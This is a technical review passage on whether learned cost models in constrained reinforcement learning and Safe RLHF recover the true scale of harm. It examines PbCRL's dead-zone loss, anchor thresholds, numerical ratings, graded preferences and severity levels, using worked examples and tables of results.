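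The closest test is by Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2025), who adapted Safe RLHF to offline control in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*. (Varakantham is also an author of the RLSF paper.) They used CDT, an algorithm that predicts actions from the recorded runs and a target cost, to train one version with the true rewards and costs and another with learned ones. The next table gives the average costs of both versions, scaled so that the limit is 1.

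| Group of tasks | True rewards and costs | Learned rewards and costs |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium robots (10 tasks) | 1.24 | 1.50 |
| Bullet robots (4 tasks) | 1.00 | 1.71 |
| MetaDrive driving (3 tasks) | 0.60 | 1.28 |

The average true costs are higher with learned costs, as in the experiment by Li and colleagues, but the results vary widely by task. Learned costs raised the true cost in five of the ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks and lowered it in the other five. In one Button task it rose from 1.60 to 3.96, and in another it fell from 1.68 to 0.78. A consistent compression of high costs would not by itself produce this pattern.

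The two versions also differed in more than their cost models, because the second had to learn its rewards too. The comparisons in the dataset were about reward, and the safety information came from yes-or-no labels on segments, so the test is probably better evidence about learned costs in general than about comparisons of harm. The true-cost version is also a poor benchmark here, because it exceeded the limit in 10 of the 17 tasks.

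Offline algorithms often exceed cost limits even when the costs are correct. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, found that CDT stayed within the limit in only 5 of 15 tasks when given the true cost of every step. Two other algorithms given the true costs did so in four and two tasks. Exceeding the limit in an offline experiment is therefore weak evidence that the cost model is wrong.

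Haroon and Fleming had more success without averaging learned scores over a policy's runs to check a limit. They trained a Bradley-Terry model on comparisons of short segments and used it to rank whole recorded runs from safe to unsafe. They chose a cutoff in the ranking using 200 yes-or-no labels, each recording whether a run had exceeded the limit, and trained a new policy to imitate the runs on the safe side. The policy stayed within the limit in 12 of 15 tasks, but in only 4 when further comparisons replaced the 200 labels. Replacing the labels with exact costs brought no improvement.

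The selection depends on the order of the runs and on a cut-off, so compressing the highest scores does no harm as long as the order stays the same. Haroon and Fleming also found that a model's accuracy on held-out comparisons did not predict whether a policy trained directly on its step-by-step values would be safe, which supports the result from Button. However, a good selection did not always produce a safe policy. In a swimming task, only 14.5% of the selected runs exceeded the limit of 20, but the policy that imitated them had an average cost of 58.9.

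Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, report a more favourable result. The cost model they learned from a set of runs that people would not prefer recovered the true cost function in most environments. When the true cost of a step is 0 or 1, as in Safety-Gymnasium, a model can do this by recognising unsafe steps, without learning how bad each one is. Their model suits such a task well because it estimates how likely a behaviour is to be non-preferred. It would be less suitable if a light touch cost 1 and a crash cost 100.

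All of these results rely on feedback computed from true costs or on existing benchmark data. Gong and colleagues also ran a small test in which people labelled recordings of driving at an intersection and in a U-turn. Human judges later watched 30 runs from each method without knowing which method produced them. They judged 63% of the runs from the adapted Safe RLHF safe, compared with 85% for a method that learns a policy directly from the feedback, without a cost model. The two methods rank the same way in the simulated results. But judgments of whether a run is safe don't measure expected cost, and without a method trained on true costs for comparison, we can't tell how much of the difference came from the learned costs.

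## Does pushing unsafe costs upward correct the error?

If a cost model scores severe runs too low, an obvious remedy is to push those scores up during training. Li and colleagues do this in a method they call preference-based constrained reinforcement learning (PbCRL). In their simulated tasks, it brought the policies' true costs back under the limits. However, their proof doesn't show that the scores regain the right spacing, and their experiments give only partial evidence of it.

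### The dead zone

PbCRL learns from comparisons and safety labels, like the standard model, and keeps the same ranking loss. The change is in the safety loss, which treats the two labels differently:

safe run: −ln σ(−Ĉ)

unsafe run: −ln σ(Ĉ − m)

Here m is the size of the dead zone, which Li and colleagues initially set to 1. A safe run must still score below zero, but an unsafe run must now score above m. An unsafe run that scores exactly m has a loss of 0.693, the same as a run that scores zero in the standard model.

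Suppose an unsafe run scores 1. Without a dead zone, the safety loss pushes the score up with a strength of 1 − σ(1) = 0.269. With m = 1, the strength is 1 − σ(0) = 0.5. The table gives the strength at other scores.

| Score of the unsafe run | Push without a dead zone | Push with m = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.731 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.269 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.047 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 0.0009 |

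The dead zone shifts the pattern up by one unit, so a run at 2 now gets the push that a run at 1 used to get. The push still fades as the score rises. At a score of 8, it is nearly three times as strong as before but still almost zero.

### A reward for spread-out scores

The third term in the loss is

−ζ · Var(Ĉ) / H

Var(Ĉ) is the variance of the scores, H is the entropy of the preference probabilities, and ζ is a small weight. Entropy measures uncertainty: it is 0.69 when a preference is equally likely to go either way and 0.19 when the two scores differ by 3. The loss therefore falls when the scores spread out and the preferences become more certain. Li and colleagues call the ratio a signal-to-noise ratio.

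This term is meant to help train the policy. A cost model can rank runs correctly while giving them all nearly the same score, but the policy then gets little information about which actions to avoid. The gradient of the expected learned cost equals the covariance between a run's score and the gradient of its log-probability under the policy. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the squared size of the expected cost's gradient is at most the variance of the scores times the variance of the log-probability gradients, so more variance in the scores raises this upper bound.

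A higher ceiling doesn't guarantee a more useful gradient, though. Doubling every score quadruples the variance but has the same effect on the policy as doubling λ. The combined loss also has no minimum, because scaling up all the scores enough increases the variance term faster than the other terms, so the size of the scores depends partly on when training stops.

In the Goal task, the variance term mostly affected the speed of learning. Halfway through training, the true cost was 18.4 with the chosen weight of 0.001 and 24.8 without the term. By the end, the costs were practically equal, at 18.5 with the term and 18.4 without it, so the term can't explain the lower final cost, at least in Goal. The final return was higher with the term (23.4 against 20.7), but a weight of 0.01 made training unstable and cut the final return to 6.5.

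### Training in two stages

Li and colleagues first train the cost model on the 18,000 stored queries, with m fixed. They then train the policy with a Lagrange multiplier and a learned limit of zero. Every so often they label a small batch of the policy's new runs, adjust m, and retrain the cost model on the enlarged dataset. A full training run took about five hours on one graphics card, compared with about six for the methods that collect all their feedback during policy training.

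The adjustment of m compares two shares. One is the share of new runs that the cost model scores above zero, and the other is the share labelled unsafe. The rule tries to minimise

(predicted unsafe share − observed unsafe share)²

If the model scores 10% of the runs above zero but 20% have unsafe labels, it underestimates the risk, and a larger m should help. If it scores 30% of the runs above zero, m should shrink. Li and colleagues use the share of unsafe runs because the average true cost isn't available.

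They describe the adjustment as gradient descent on m. As written, the predicted share is a count of positive scores, which changes in jumps and doesn't contain m, so any implementation needs some approximation. A simple version would raise m by a fixed step whenever the predicted share is too low.

### What the proof establishes

Li and colleagues compare training with and without a dead zone, using only the safety loss. They prove that if an unsafe run starts with the same score in both versions, its score is higher with the dead zone after any number of updates. The proof is by induction. From any given score, the dead zone produces a larger increase, and for any ordinary step size, the version with the higher score before an update also has the higher score after it.

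The share of unsafe runs scoring above a given level is therefore at least as large as before. Li and colleagues conclude that the dead zone encourages heavy-tailed costs and so brings the learned limit closer to the true one. But the theorem doesn't imply heavier tails, because a uniform upward shift would also satisfy it. If the scores of the unsafe runs were normally distributed, adding 1 to all of them would put more runs above any high level without making the tail heavier.

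The lead also has an upper limit. When training starts at zero and takes small steps, the time needed to reach a score c is proportional to c + e^(−m)(e^c − 1). Setting m to zero gives the earlier formula. The next table shows an unsafe run's score after different training times.

| Training time | No dead zone | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 6.5 |
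| 1,000 | 6.9 | 7.9 | 8.9 |

The dead zone never adds more than m, and with long training it adds almost exactly m. This calculation doesn't use the true cost, so under the safety loss alone, an unsafe run that cost 21 and one that cost 100 would follow the same path to the same score. The theorem therefore covers something close to a uniform shift of the unsafe scores. Whether the full method recovers the true distribution is an empirical question.

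Li and colleagues also prove that the whole procedure converges to a locally optimal policy for the learned problem, in which the policy must satisfy E[Ĉ] ≤ 0. The proof assumes that the cost model converges on its own and leaves out the updates of m. A policy that is locally optimal under the learned limit could still violate the true one, as the standard model's policies did.

### The ten runs again

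In the ten-run example, the policy broke its limit, but the learned scores added up to −17, a mean of −1.7. Each of the two unsafe scores would have to rise by 8.5 to bring the mean to zero, and by 10.5 to match the mean of 0.4 that the true spacing gives.

By the calculation above, a dead zone of 1 adds at most 1 to each unsafe score. This would raise the mean to at most −1.5, so the policy would still appear safe.

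The online adjustment doesn't correct the error either. The cost model scores two of the ten runs above zero, and two of the ten are labeled unsafe. The predicted and observed shares are both 20%, so the mismatch is zero and m doesn't change. The rule can detect a zero point that puts runs on the wrong side, but it can't detect that the unsafe runs score too low. The shares can also match when the model misclassifies runs, if it misses one unsafe run and flags one safe run.

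No rule based on the same feedback could do better if each run had its own score. Suppose the two unsafe runs had cost 21 and 22 instead of 60 and 100. All the comparisons and labels would be the same, but the true mean would be 10.3, far below the limit. A dead zone large enough to reveal the violation in the original example would make this policy look unsafe.

The robot tasks may avoid this problem, because pushing up the cost of an unsafe run there changes the scores of its individual steps. If the network responds by raising the cost of entering a hazard, the cost of a run with 100 hazard steps rises five times as much as that of a run with 20. A dead zone of 1 could then stretch the tail far more than the theorem suggests. But the costs of safe runs with a few hazard steps would also rise, which could push some of them above zero and make the learned limit too strict. The theory doesn't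 cover either effect.

### True costs under the new model

With PbCRL, the average true costs were below the limits in all three navigation tasks.

| Task | Limit | True cost, standard model | True cost, PbCRL | Return, PbCRL | Return, trained on true costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 26.97 | 18.50 ± 2.03 | 23.41 | 23.50 |
| Push | 35 | 41.85 | 34.86 ± 3.13 | 3.20 | 4.77 |
| Button | 40 | 50.78 | 37.51 ± 5.65 | 8.73 | 8.96 |

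In Goal and Button, the policies earned about as much reward as those trained on the simulator's true costs. In Push, they earned a third less than the policies trained on true costs, and also less than the standard model's policies.

The true costs in the three locomotion tasks were between 4.62 and 4.85 under a limit of 5. The standard model had hardly exceeded that limit, so there was little to correct. PbCRL's return was 10% to 13% below that of the policies trained on true costs. In the two driving tasks, the costs were 0.07 and 0.08 under a limit of 0.1. When Li and colleagues set the limit to 20 in all six Safety-Gymnasium tasks, the costs ranged from 17.84 to 20.66 and slightly exceeded the limit in HalfCheetah and Push.

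These are good results, and the improvement in Goal is much larger than the variation between random seeds. But they don't show that the cost model recovered the tail, because a final cost below the limit can come from correctly spaced scores or from uniformly higher ones. A small uniform shift may be enough. Nobody has measured how much the average score changes per point of true cost, but if it were about 0.12, a shift of 1 would lower the true cost at which the learned limit binds by about 8 points, roughly the improvement in Goal.

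The distributions of scores are better evidence. The 2-Wasserstein distance between learned and true costs fell from 42.7 to 16.8 in Goal, from 36.5 to 20.3 in Push and from 78.8 to 44.3 in Button. Li and colleagues also plotted PbCRL's scores for the 5,000 Goal runs on which the standard model's scores had looked symmetric. PbCRL's had a long right tail, like the true costs, and their average was correctly above the limit.

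The plot suggests that the scores didn't all shift by the same amount. It doesn't rule out a shift of only the unsafe scores, which would also stretch the distribution to the right. Plotting learned cost against true cost for the unsafe runs alone would help show whether PbCRL recovers the spacing of their costs. If it does, the points should lie near a straight line. If it only raises the unsafe runs as a group, the curve would flatten at high costs, as it does in the ten-run example.

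In the blocked-road driving task, the two models were almost equally far from the true distribution, so the improvement probably came from something other than the distribution's overall shape, perhaps a different zero point.

### How large should the dead zone be?

Li and colleagues tried four sizes in Goal and Push. The limits were again 20 and 35.

| Dead zone m | Goal: true cost | Goal: return | Goal: distance | Push: true cost | Push: return | Push: distance |
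|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.05 | 24.55 | 38.9 | 42.50 | 4.15 | 36.1 |
| 0.1 | 27.46 | 24.79 | 33.5 | 40.26 | 3.81 | 35.8 |
| 1 | 18.50 | 23.41 | 16.8 | 34.86 | 3.20 | 20.3 |
| 2 | 16.49 | 22.51 | 29.1 | 30.91 | 2.96 | 23.6 |

The true cost falls steadily as the dead zone grows. The distance to the true distribution falls until m = 1 and then rises, which Li and colleagues interpret as overcorrection. A dead zone of 2 makes the policies more cautious than the limit requires and distorts the scores.

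Setting m = 1 worked in both tasks despite their different limits, which is a point in its favour. But the tasks have a lot in common. In both, an unsafe step costs 1, runs last 1,000 steps and the same kind of network learns the costs. The dead zone is measured in units of score, and the unit depends on things like the variance term and the length of training, so a value that works for one robot might be far too small or too large for a different cost model.

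The right value of m would also be hard to find without the true costs, because the distance that identifies m = 1 as the best choice can't be computed without them. Ranking accuracy would have been misleading in Goal, where it rose from 84% with no dead zone to 88% with m = 2. In Push, it was 86% for both m = 1 and m = 2, so it couldn't have distinguished between them.

In principle, the online adjustment should make the starting value of m less important. The sizes in the table are starting values for the offline stage, and the results for m = 1 come from the full method, which includes the online stage. If the other versions also went through that stage, the adjustment did not make the results converge, since final costs in Goal still ranged from 16.49 to 28.05. That would be expected, because the rule stops at any m that leaves the right proportion of scores above zero.

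### Offline training alone

Another test left out the online stage. The true cost rose from 18.50 to 22.70 in Goal and from 34.86 to 37.48 in Push. This offline version exceeded both limits, but by less than half as much as the standard model did. Its return was slightly higher than the full method's in both tasks.

A dead zone in the offline stage can thus remove much of the error, but in these tasks it did not remove all of it. The online stage both adjusts m and adds fresh labels from the current policy, and Li and colleagues did not test the two separately. The fresh labels could plausibly account for most of the difference. As a policy learns, it reaches situations that are rare in the stored runs, and a cost model can be wrong about them whatever the size of its dead zone.

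### Why not simply lower the limit?

A simpler remedy would be to train the standard model under a stricter limit. Li and colleagues tried this in Goal, with limits of 18, 15 and 10 instead of 20. The stricter limits reduced the true cost, but Li and colleagues report a worse trade-off between reward and safety than with PbCRL.

Some loss of reward is unavoidable when costs fall. In *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark in which agents navigate by vision, tighter cost limits also led to lower rewards for PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. A fair comparison is therefore between rewards at equal true cost. PbCRL does well by this standard in Goal, where its policy earned almost the same reward as the one trained on true costs, at a slightly lower true cost.

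Li and colleagues add that lowering the limit may not be possible in practice, because the limit is implicit in people's safety labels and its value is unknown. This is true of the limit in units of true cost, but an engineer can always require a lower average score, as Dai and colleagues did when they required an average of −3 or less from their language model. The engineer doesn't know how much true cost that margin represents. The size of the dead zone raises the same difficulty, so it is hard to count this against only one of the two remedies.

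Lowering the limit on the average score affects every policy equally. A margin large enough to reveal the violation would therefore also reject a policy whose runs all cost 15, as would adding a constant in the ten-run example. Raising only the unsafe scores avoids this because that policy has no unsafe runs, so its average stays at −1.

However, raising all unsafe scores equally produces errors of its own. Adding 10.5 to each gives the ten runs the correct mean. But a policy with half its runs at a cost of 10 and half at 24 has a true mean of 17, within the limit of 20. Its lower-cost runs score −2 and the others score 0.1 + 10.5 = 10.6, so the mean score is 4.3 and the policy appears to be far over the limit. The multiplier would then push the policy to eliminate small excesses that the real limit allows. A run that cost 100 would score 12.5, hardly more than a run that cost 24.

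Which error matters more depends on the policies that training produces. Raising all unsafe costs by the same large amount may do little harm if most unsafe runs are far over the limit, but it could greatly reduce reward if many are only just over it.

### A small language-model test

In an experiment they call preliminary, Li and colleagues also tried PbCRL on Llama-3.2-1B, a small and now old language model. They trained it on the Safe RLHF dataset and had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compare its answers with those it gave before this training.

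| Method | Judged more helpful | Judged more harmless | Average learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 72.5% | 60.7% | −0.57 |
| Safe RLHF | 79.4% | 76.5% | −2.97 |
| PbCRL | 80.7% | 82.1% | −3.03 |

PbCRL did better on both judgments, by 5.6 percentage points on harmlessness but only 1.3 on helpfulness. This suggests that the method can improve a language model's answers, but it doesn't test absolute calibration. A win rate measures how often the judge preferred one model's answers to another's, not how harmful those answers were. The average costs can't test calibration either, because they come from a learned cost model whose zero and spacing are in doubt.

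The limit was also easy to meet in this test, since even the version trained only for reward had an average learned cost below zero. Li and colleagues explain that helpful answers in this dataset also tend to be harmless, whereas a robot usually has to give up some speed to avoid collisions. A test of calibration would need answers whose harm was measured independently, including some that are severely harmful, and a policy that earns more reward by causing harm.

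### When people supply the labels

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes feedback without mistakes, like the program's labels in the simulated tasks.

With human labels, the dead zone also moves the zero point. Under the safety loss alone, a run that annotators disagree about scores zero in the standard model if half of them call it unsafe. That share falls to about 41% with m = 1 and about 36% with m = 2, and a run that splits annotators evenly scores m/2. This may be a sensible precaution, but it makes the learned limit depend on how much people disagree as well as on what they consider acceptable.

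Li and colleagues corrupted some of the comparison labels at random and measured each model's distance from the true cost distribution. In Goal, PbCRL's distance rose from 16.8 with clean labels to 24.5 with 5% corrupted and 36.8 with 10%. It was still well below the standard model's at those levels, but with 30% corrupted it reached 82.8, slightly worse than the standard model's. In the blocked-road task, the two models were within one point of each other at every noise level. These distances may not track the policies' final true costs, so the test doesn't show whether a policy trained on noisy labels would keep to its limit.

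The stored runs probably helped too. They came from an agent trained on the true costs, so many were probably close to the limit, on both sides of it, where safety labels are most informative about the zero point. A company with recordings from only very cautious drivers would have almost no unsafe runs for the dead zone to push upward, while one with recordings from reckless drivers would have few safe runs to show where the limit lies.

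## What do ratings and anchors add?

If runs with costs of 21 and 100 get the same safety label and the same comparison results, no dead zone can distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires asking people a different question. One option is an anchor, a judgment that ties a score to a fixed point, such as whether a run's cost exceeds a stated amount. A safety label is an anchor with a single threshold. People can also rate each outcome on a numerical scale, judge how much worse one outcome is than another, or sort outcomes by severity. Each method supplies different information that comparisons leave out.

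### A second threshold

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that two thresholds are enough for a model that learns two numbers per outcome. The first is the mean μ of people's judgments of the outcome, and the second is their standard deviation s. Bradley-Terry assumes the same amount of noise for every outcome, whereas this model allows some outcomes to be more contentious than others. Written for costs instead of rewards, the model is

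P(A worse than B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose drive A has a mean of 42 and a standard deviation of 16, and drive B has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 12. The square root of 16² + 12² is 20, so the probability is Φ(32/20) = Φ(1.6), or about 94.5%. Adding 100 to both means leaves this probability unchanged, and so does doubling all four numbers, because 64/40 is also 1.6. Comparisons alone therefore cannot determine the zero or the unit of the scale. Bradley-Terry measures scores in units of a fixed noise, but a model that learns the noise has no such fixed unit.

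Now suppose people also say whether each drive's cost exceeds τ₁ and whether it exceeds a higher threshold τ₂. The share who say yes to threshold k is

q_k = Φ((μ − τ_k) / s)

Let z_k be the number for which Φ(z_k) = q_k. The two shares then give two equations, μ − τ₁ = s·z₁ and μ − τ₂ = s·z₂. Subtracting one from the other removes μ:

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

μ = τ₁ + s·z₁

If 97.7% of people say that drive A's cost exceeds the first threshold, 10, and 30.9% say that it exceeds the second, 50, then z₁ = 2 and z₂ = −0.5. The only standard deviation and mean that fit both shares are 40/2.5 = 16 and 10 + 16 × 2 = 42.

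With only the lower threshold, a mean of 14 and a standard deviation of 2 would fit just as well, since that mean is also two standard deviations above 10. Comparisons would narrow this down, but stretching all the means and standard deviations around the threshold by the same factor would still leave every probability unchanged. For a language model, the factor could differ between prompts, which can change the sign of the average cost. If half the prompts have a mean cost of −2 and half have a mean cost of 1, the overall mean is −0.5. Stretching only the second half by a factor of 3 makes it +0.5. A second threshold rules out this stretching.

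The thresholds must have known costs, though. If people judge whether an answer is "mildly harmful" or "severely harmful", somebody still has to assign a cost to each of those two thresholds, and those costs set the scale's zero and unit.

The theorem also assumes that the shares are known exactly, but they are hard to measure for very bad outcomes. A drive with a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 20 is 7.5 standard deviations above the upper threshold, so practically everyone says yes to both questions. At a mean of 120, about one person in 4,300 would say no to the upper question. A few hundred answers wouldn't be enough to distinguish the two drives. Large gaps in comparisons cause the same difficulty. The natural remedy is to put a threshold among the severe outcomes, because when the worst tenth of runs contributes most of the average cost, thresholds near the typical run leave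 most of that cost unmeasured.

### Anchors from other models

Fang and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data, where they knew the true means and standard deviations. The model recovered both with two anchors but not without anchors. When they replaced up to 40% of the anchor labels with wrong ones, the results got worse but stayed better than without anchors.

Existing preference datasets for language models don't have anchor labels, so three other AI systems supplied them. One was Skywork, an existing reward model. The other two were language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which graded each answer on six qualities. The thresholds were the 25th and 75th percentiles of each system's scores on the training data.

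The next table shows accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. The last row shows the accuracy of the label sources themselves.

| Model size and training data | Bradley-Terry | Mean and variance, no anchors | Anchors from Skywork | Anchors from V4-Pro | Anchors from V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, MultiPref | 71.7% | 73.2% | 82.1% | 78.4% | 80.4% |
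| 3B, HelpSteer3 | 79.4% | 78.7% | 82.7% | 79.9% | 83.8% |
| 8B, MultiPref | 72.6% | 78.3% | 82.9% | 80.7% | 83.1% |
| 8B, HelpSteer2 | 87.1% | 88.2% | 88.0% | 88.8% | 87.6% |
| Label source alone | | | 93.1% | 86.1% | 81.7% |

Anchors helped a lot on MultiPref but hardly at all on HelpSteer2 with the larger model. They also helped in reinforcement learning, where training against the mean-and-variance model without anchors soon led to answers that a separate, stronger reward model scored lower.

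Some of the improvement probably comes from copying a better model. Skywork alone is more accurate than every model trained on its labels, and the baselines weren't trained on those labels. But copying can't explain all of the improvement, because three of the four models on this list with anchors from V4-Flash did better than V4-Flash itself. A fairer baseline would be a Bradley-Terry model also trained on Skywork's or DeepSeek's comparisons.

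The bigger problem for a cost limit is that the scale comes from the label source. A threshold at the 75th percentile separates the best quarter of the training answers from the rest, so a different set of answers would move it. The DeepSeek scores also give safety a weight of only 10%. An answer with 10 out of 10 for every other quality and 1 for safety scores 9.1, while a harmless answer with 8 for everything scores 8. These anchors can fix a scale of general quality, but using its zero as a safety limit would be a mistake.

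RewardBench couldn't reveal such a mistake because it only compares scores. Only the artificial data tested whether the method recovers absolute values, and its thresholds were correct by construction.

### Rating every answer

A more direct approach is to have people rate each answer and train a model to predict the rating. This is ordinary regression, usually with a squared-error loss. If four people rate an answer 1, 1, 2 and 4, the prediction that minimizes this loss is their mean, 2. Squared error suits a limit on an average because the mean prediction should match the mean rating on data like the training data.

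*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) compared regression with Bradley-Terry training on the same prompts and answers. Annotators first rated each answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and other qualities. They then chose the better of two answers and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. The training set had 6,766 pairs, and the base model was Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

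Two of the Bradley-Terry versions used the strength of the preference. The margin version subtracts m from the score gap inside the loss, where m is 1, 2 or 3 depending on the strength. This affects gaps in roughly the same way that the dead zone affects the scores of unsafe runs. The scaled version multiplies the loss by m, as if stronger preferences appeared more often in the data.

| Training method | RewardBench, overall | RewardBench, safety |
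|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 94.6 |
| Bradley-Terry, direction only | 91.5 | 90.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, margin | 91.5 | 94.6 |
| Bradley-Terry, scaled | 92.7 | 93.2 |
| Scaled, starting from the regression model | 93.7 | 94.3 |

Extrapolating the last model's weights then raised its overall score to 94.1. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data doesn't matter much, as long as training uses all the information in it.

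This conclusion holds for choosing the better of two answers, but the absolute values of the two kinds of score differ greatly. The regression model's predictions usually stayed between 0 and 4, where 0 means not helpful and 4 perfectly helpful. The best Bradley-Terry model's scores on RewardBench ran from −33.50 to 2.654, and a score could be interpreted only by comparing it with the scores of other answers to the same prompt. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend regression for selecting training data by an absolute threshold. However, the ratings measured helpfulness, and the dataset leaves out unsafe content, so the experiment doesn't show how well people can rate harm.

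Later work has mostly used the comparisons. Three papers from 2026 that reuse the dataset, including the one by Fang and colleagues, train on its preferences but not its numerical ratings. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), one of the three, repeated the test of margin against scaled training with three smaller models and two datasets. Scaled training had the higher RewardBench average in five of the six combinations of model and dataset.

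Ratings can also distort the distances between costs. Suppose people rate the harm of the ten runs from earlier, which have a true mean cost of 22, above the limit of 20. They use 0 for costs below 5, 1 for costs from 5 to just under 10, 2 for costs from 10 to 20, 3 for costs above 20 and up to 50, and 4 for anything higher. The ratings are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 4 and 4. Their mean is 1.6, and the limit lies between ratings 2 and 3, so the policy looks safe. The top rating covers costs of both 60 and 100, and would also cover a cost of 1,000.

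One could correct this by replacing each rating with the average true cost of the runs that received it. Here those averages are 2, 7, 13.3 and 80, and the mean is again 22. But this requires measuring the true cost of a sample of runs with each rating, and the averages stay valid only while new runs with that rating resemble the sampled ones.

### Are comparisons more consistent than ratings?

Evidence is mixed on whether people answer comparisons more consistently than ratings, which is one of the usual arguments for using comparisons. The other is that people find them easier. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was only 0.489 for the raw preferences, including their strengths. After cleaning, it was 0.878, compared with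 0.791 for the helpfulness ratings.

Much of that rise in kappa came from removing difficult cases. Wang and colleagues kept only the three most similar judgments of each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs whose remaining judgments still differed widely. They also dropped the 22% where the average preference rounded to zero, which are presumably the closest calls. The higher kappa therefore isn't evidence that comparing is more reliable than rating. In the harm data behind Safe RLHF, annotators agreed more often on safety labels than on harmlessness rankings.

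Comparisons capture differences that are too fine for a five-value rating scale. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues also found in early experiments that comparisons derived from ratings worked worse for Bradley-Terry training than comparisons people made directly. Overall, though, the preferences closely followed the differences in ratings, with a correlation of 0.90. Annotators rated the answers just before comparing them, which may have raised the correlation.

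Comparisons are also less affected by differences in how people use a rating scale. Suppose one annotator rates the harm of two answers 1 and 2, and a stricter one rates them 2 and 3. They agree about which answer is worse, but their ratings differ by a point. If the stricter annotator rates all the answers about medicines, those answers will get harm ratings a point higher than the other annotator would have given them. The same problem can occur with a single annotator who becomes stricter or more lenient after reading hundreds of answers.

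An annotator's personal offset cancels in a comparison, just as a prompt offset does. This cancellation lets comparisons work with both strict and lenient annotators, but it necessarily also removes any information about where zero lies on the scale.

Answers to threshold questions, like ratings, depend on how strict the annotator is, but random assignment helps. If annotators' strictness has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 12, and people's judgments of a drive otherwise have a standard deviation of 16, the two-threshold method gives the correct mean but a standard deviation of √(16² + 12²) = 20. If all the annotators are too strict, however, the mean is wrong by their shared offset, and adding annotators doesn't help. A team could combine ratings and comparisons by training on each prompt's mean rating to remove prompt offsets, and using comparisons for the differences within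 a prompt.

### Slightly worse and much worse

Asking how much worse one outcome is takes little extra time and can help measure large gaps. Afsharrad and colleagues model such answers with thresholds on the difference between two scores, where higher scores are worse. Suppose the thresholds for "slightly worse", "worse" and "much worse" are 0.5, 2 and 4, and A scores 3 points above B. The probability that an annotator calls A "much worse" is σ(3 − 4) = 27%. The probability of at least "worse" is σ(3 − 2) = 73%, so the probability of exactly "worse" is 73% − 27% = 46%.

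Plain comparisons barely distinguish a gap of 7 from a gap of 10. With graded labels, if the threshold for "much worse" were at 6, annotators would use that label in 73% of comparisons at a gap of 7 and in 98% at a gap of 10, so a hundred judgments would usually be enough to tell the two gaps apart. Well past the highest threshold, the labels also become uninformative, because nearly all annotators choose "much worse".

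Training fits the thresholds together with the scores, so nobody has to decide in advance how far apart "slightly worse" and "much worse" are. In other methods, the engineer has to choose this spacing. One method assigns a probability to each grade, for example 65%, 75%, 85% and 95%, which correspond to score gaps of 0.6, 1.1, 1.7 and 2.9 under Bradley-Terry.

However, the learned thresholds don't fix the unit when a model places every training example between the right thresholds. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that multiplying all the model's scores and thresholds by the same number above 1 then always lowers the loss. The size of the scores therefore depends on a penalty on large thresholds, much as it depends on a penalty when comparisons are error-free. The zero isn't fixed either.

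On 448 held-out examples, the best version predicted the exact grade for 29.7% and came within one grade for 72.5%. Fitting thresholds to finished reward models instead gave 16.1% and 48.7% at best. The paper also reports higher figures on validation data, about 55% and 85%. On RewardBench, the same version ranked answers better than all three simpler methods in three of six combinations of model and dataset.

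When it ranked the wrong answer higher, the average gap between the scores was also smaller, at 0.50 compared with 3.83 for plain Bradley-Terry. Some of this difference may come from the scale of the scores, because a penalty that keeps the thresholds small also keeps the scores small, so an equally serious mistake would appear as a smaller gap. Dividing each gap by the spread of that model's scores would make the comparison fairer.

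Another test suggests how well graded labels work when annotators' standards drift. Afsharrad and colleagues shifted labels by one grade, as a poorly calibrated annotator might. Even when they shifted every label, the average RewardBench score stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, compared with 0.843 for clean labels. The learned thresholds moved to compensate, which protects the ranking but also means that "much worse" doesn't correspond to a fixed difference in reward.

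Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, tested whether the grades measure anything beyond how sure people are. They set one annotator aside, looked only at pairs where all the others preferred the same answer, and checked whether strong preferences predicted the remaining annotator's choice.

| Average strength given by the others | Held-out annotator agreed |
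|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 100% |

Stronger preferences were more reliable, so the grades contain information. Agreement reached 100% in the middle group, so agreement alone can't separate that group from the strongest one, but the grades can. People nearly always choose the corrected answer, whether the correction is to spelling or to medical advice, and grades could in principle distinguish the two cases. Khorasani and colleagues caution that their test doesn't show that the grades are equally spaced.

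### Levels of severity

For harm, a natural alternative is to grade each answer by its consequences. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a successor to *BeaverTails*, labels 265,000 question-answer pairs as safe or as harmful at one of three levels. Minor harm is short-lived, and people recover from it without outside help. Moderate harm usually breaks the law and requires a government or professional response. Severe harm often affects whole groups and takes national or international resources to repair.

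These definitions refer to consequences instead of an annotator's impression, so they might drift less. They could also provide two anchors above the safety limit, where a cost model most needs them: the boundary between minor and moderate harm, and the boundary between moderate and severe harm.

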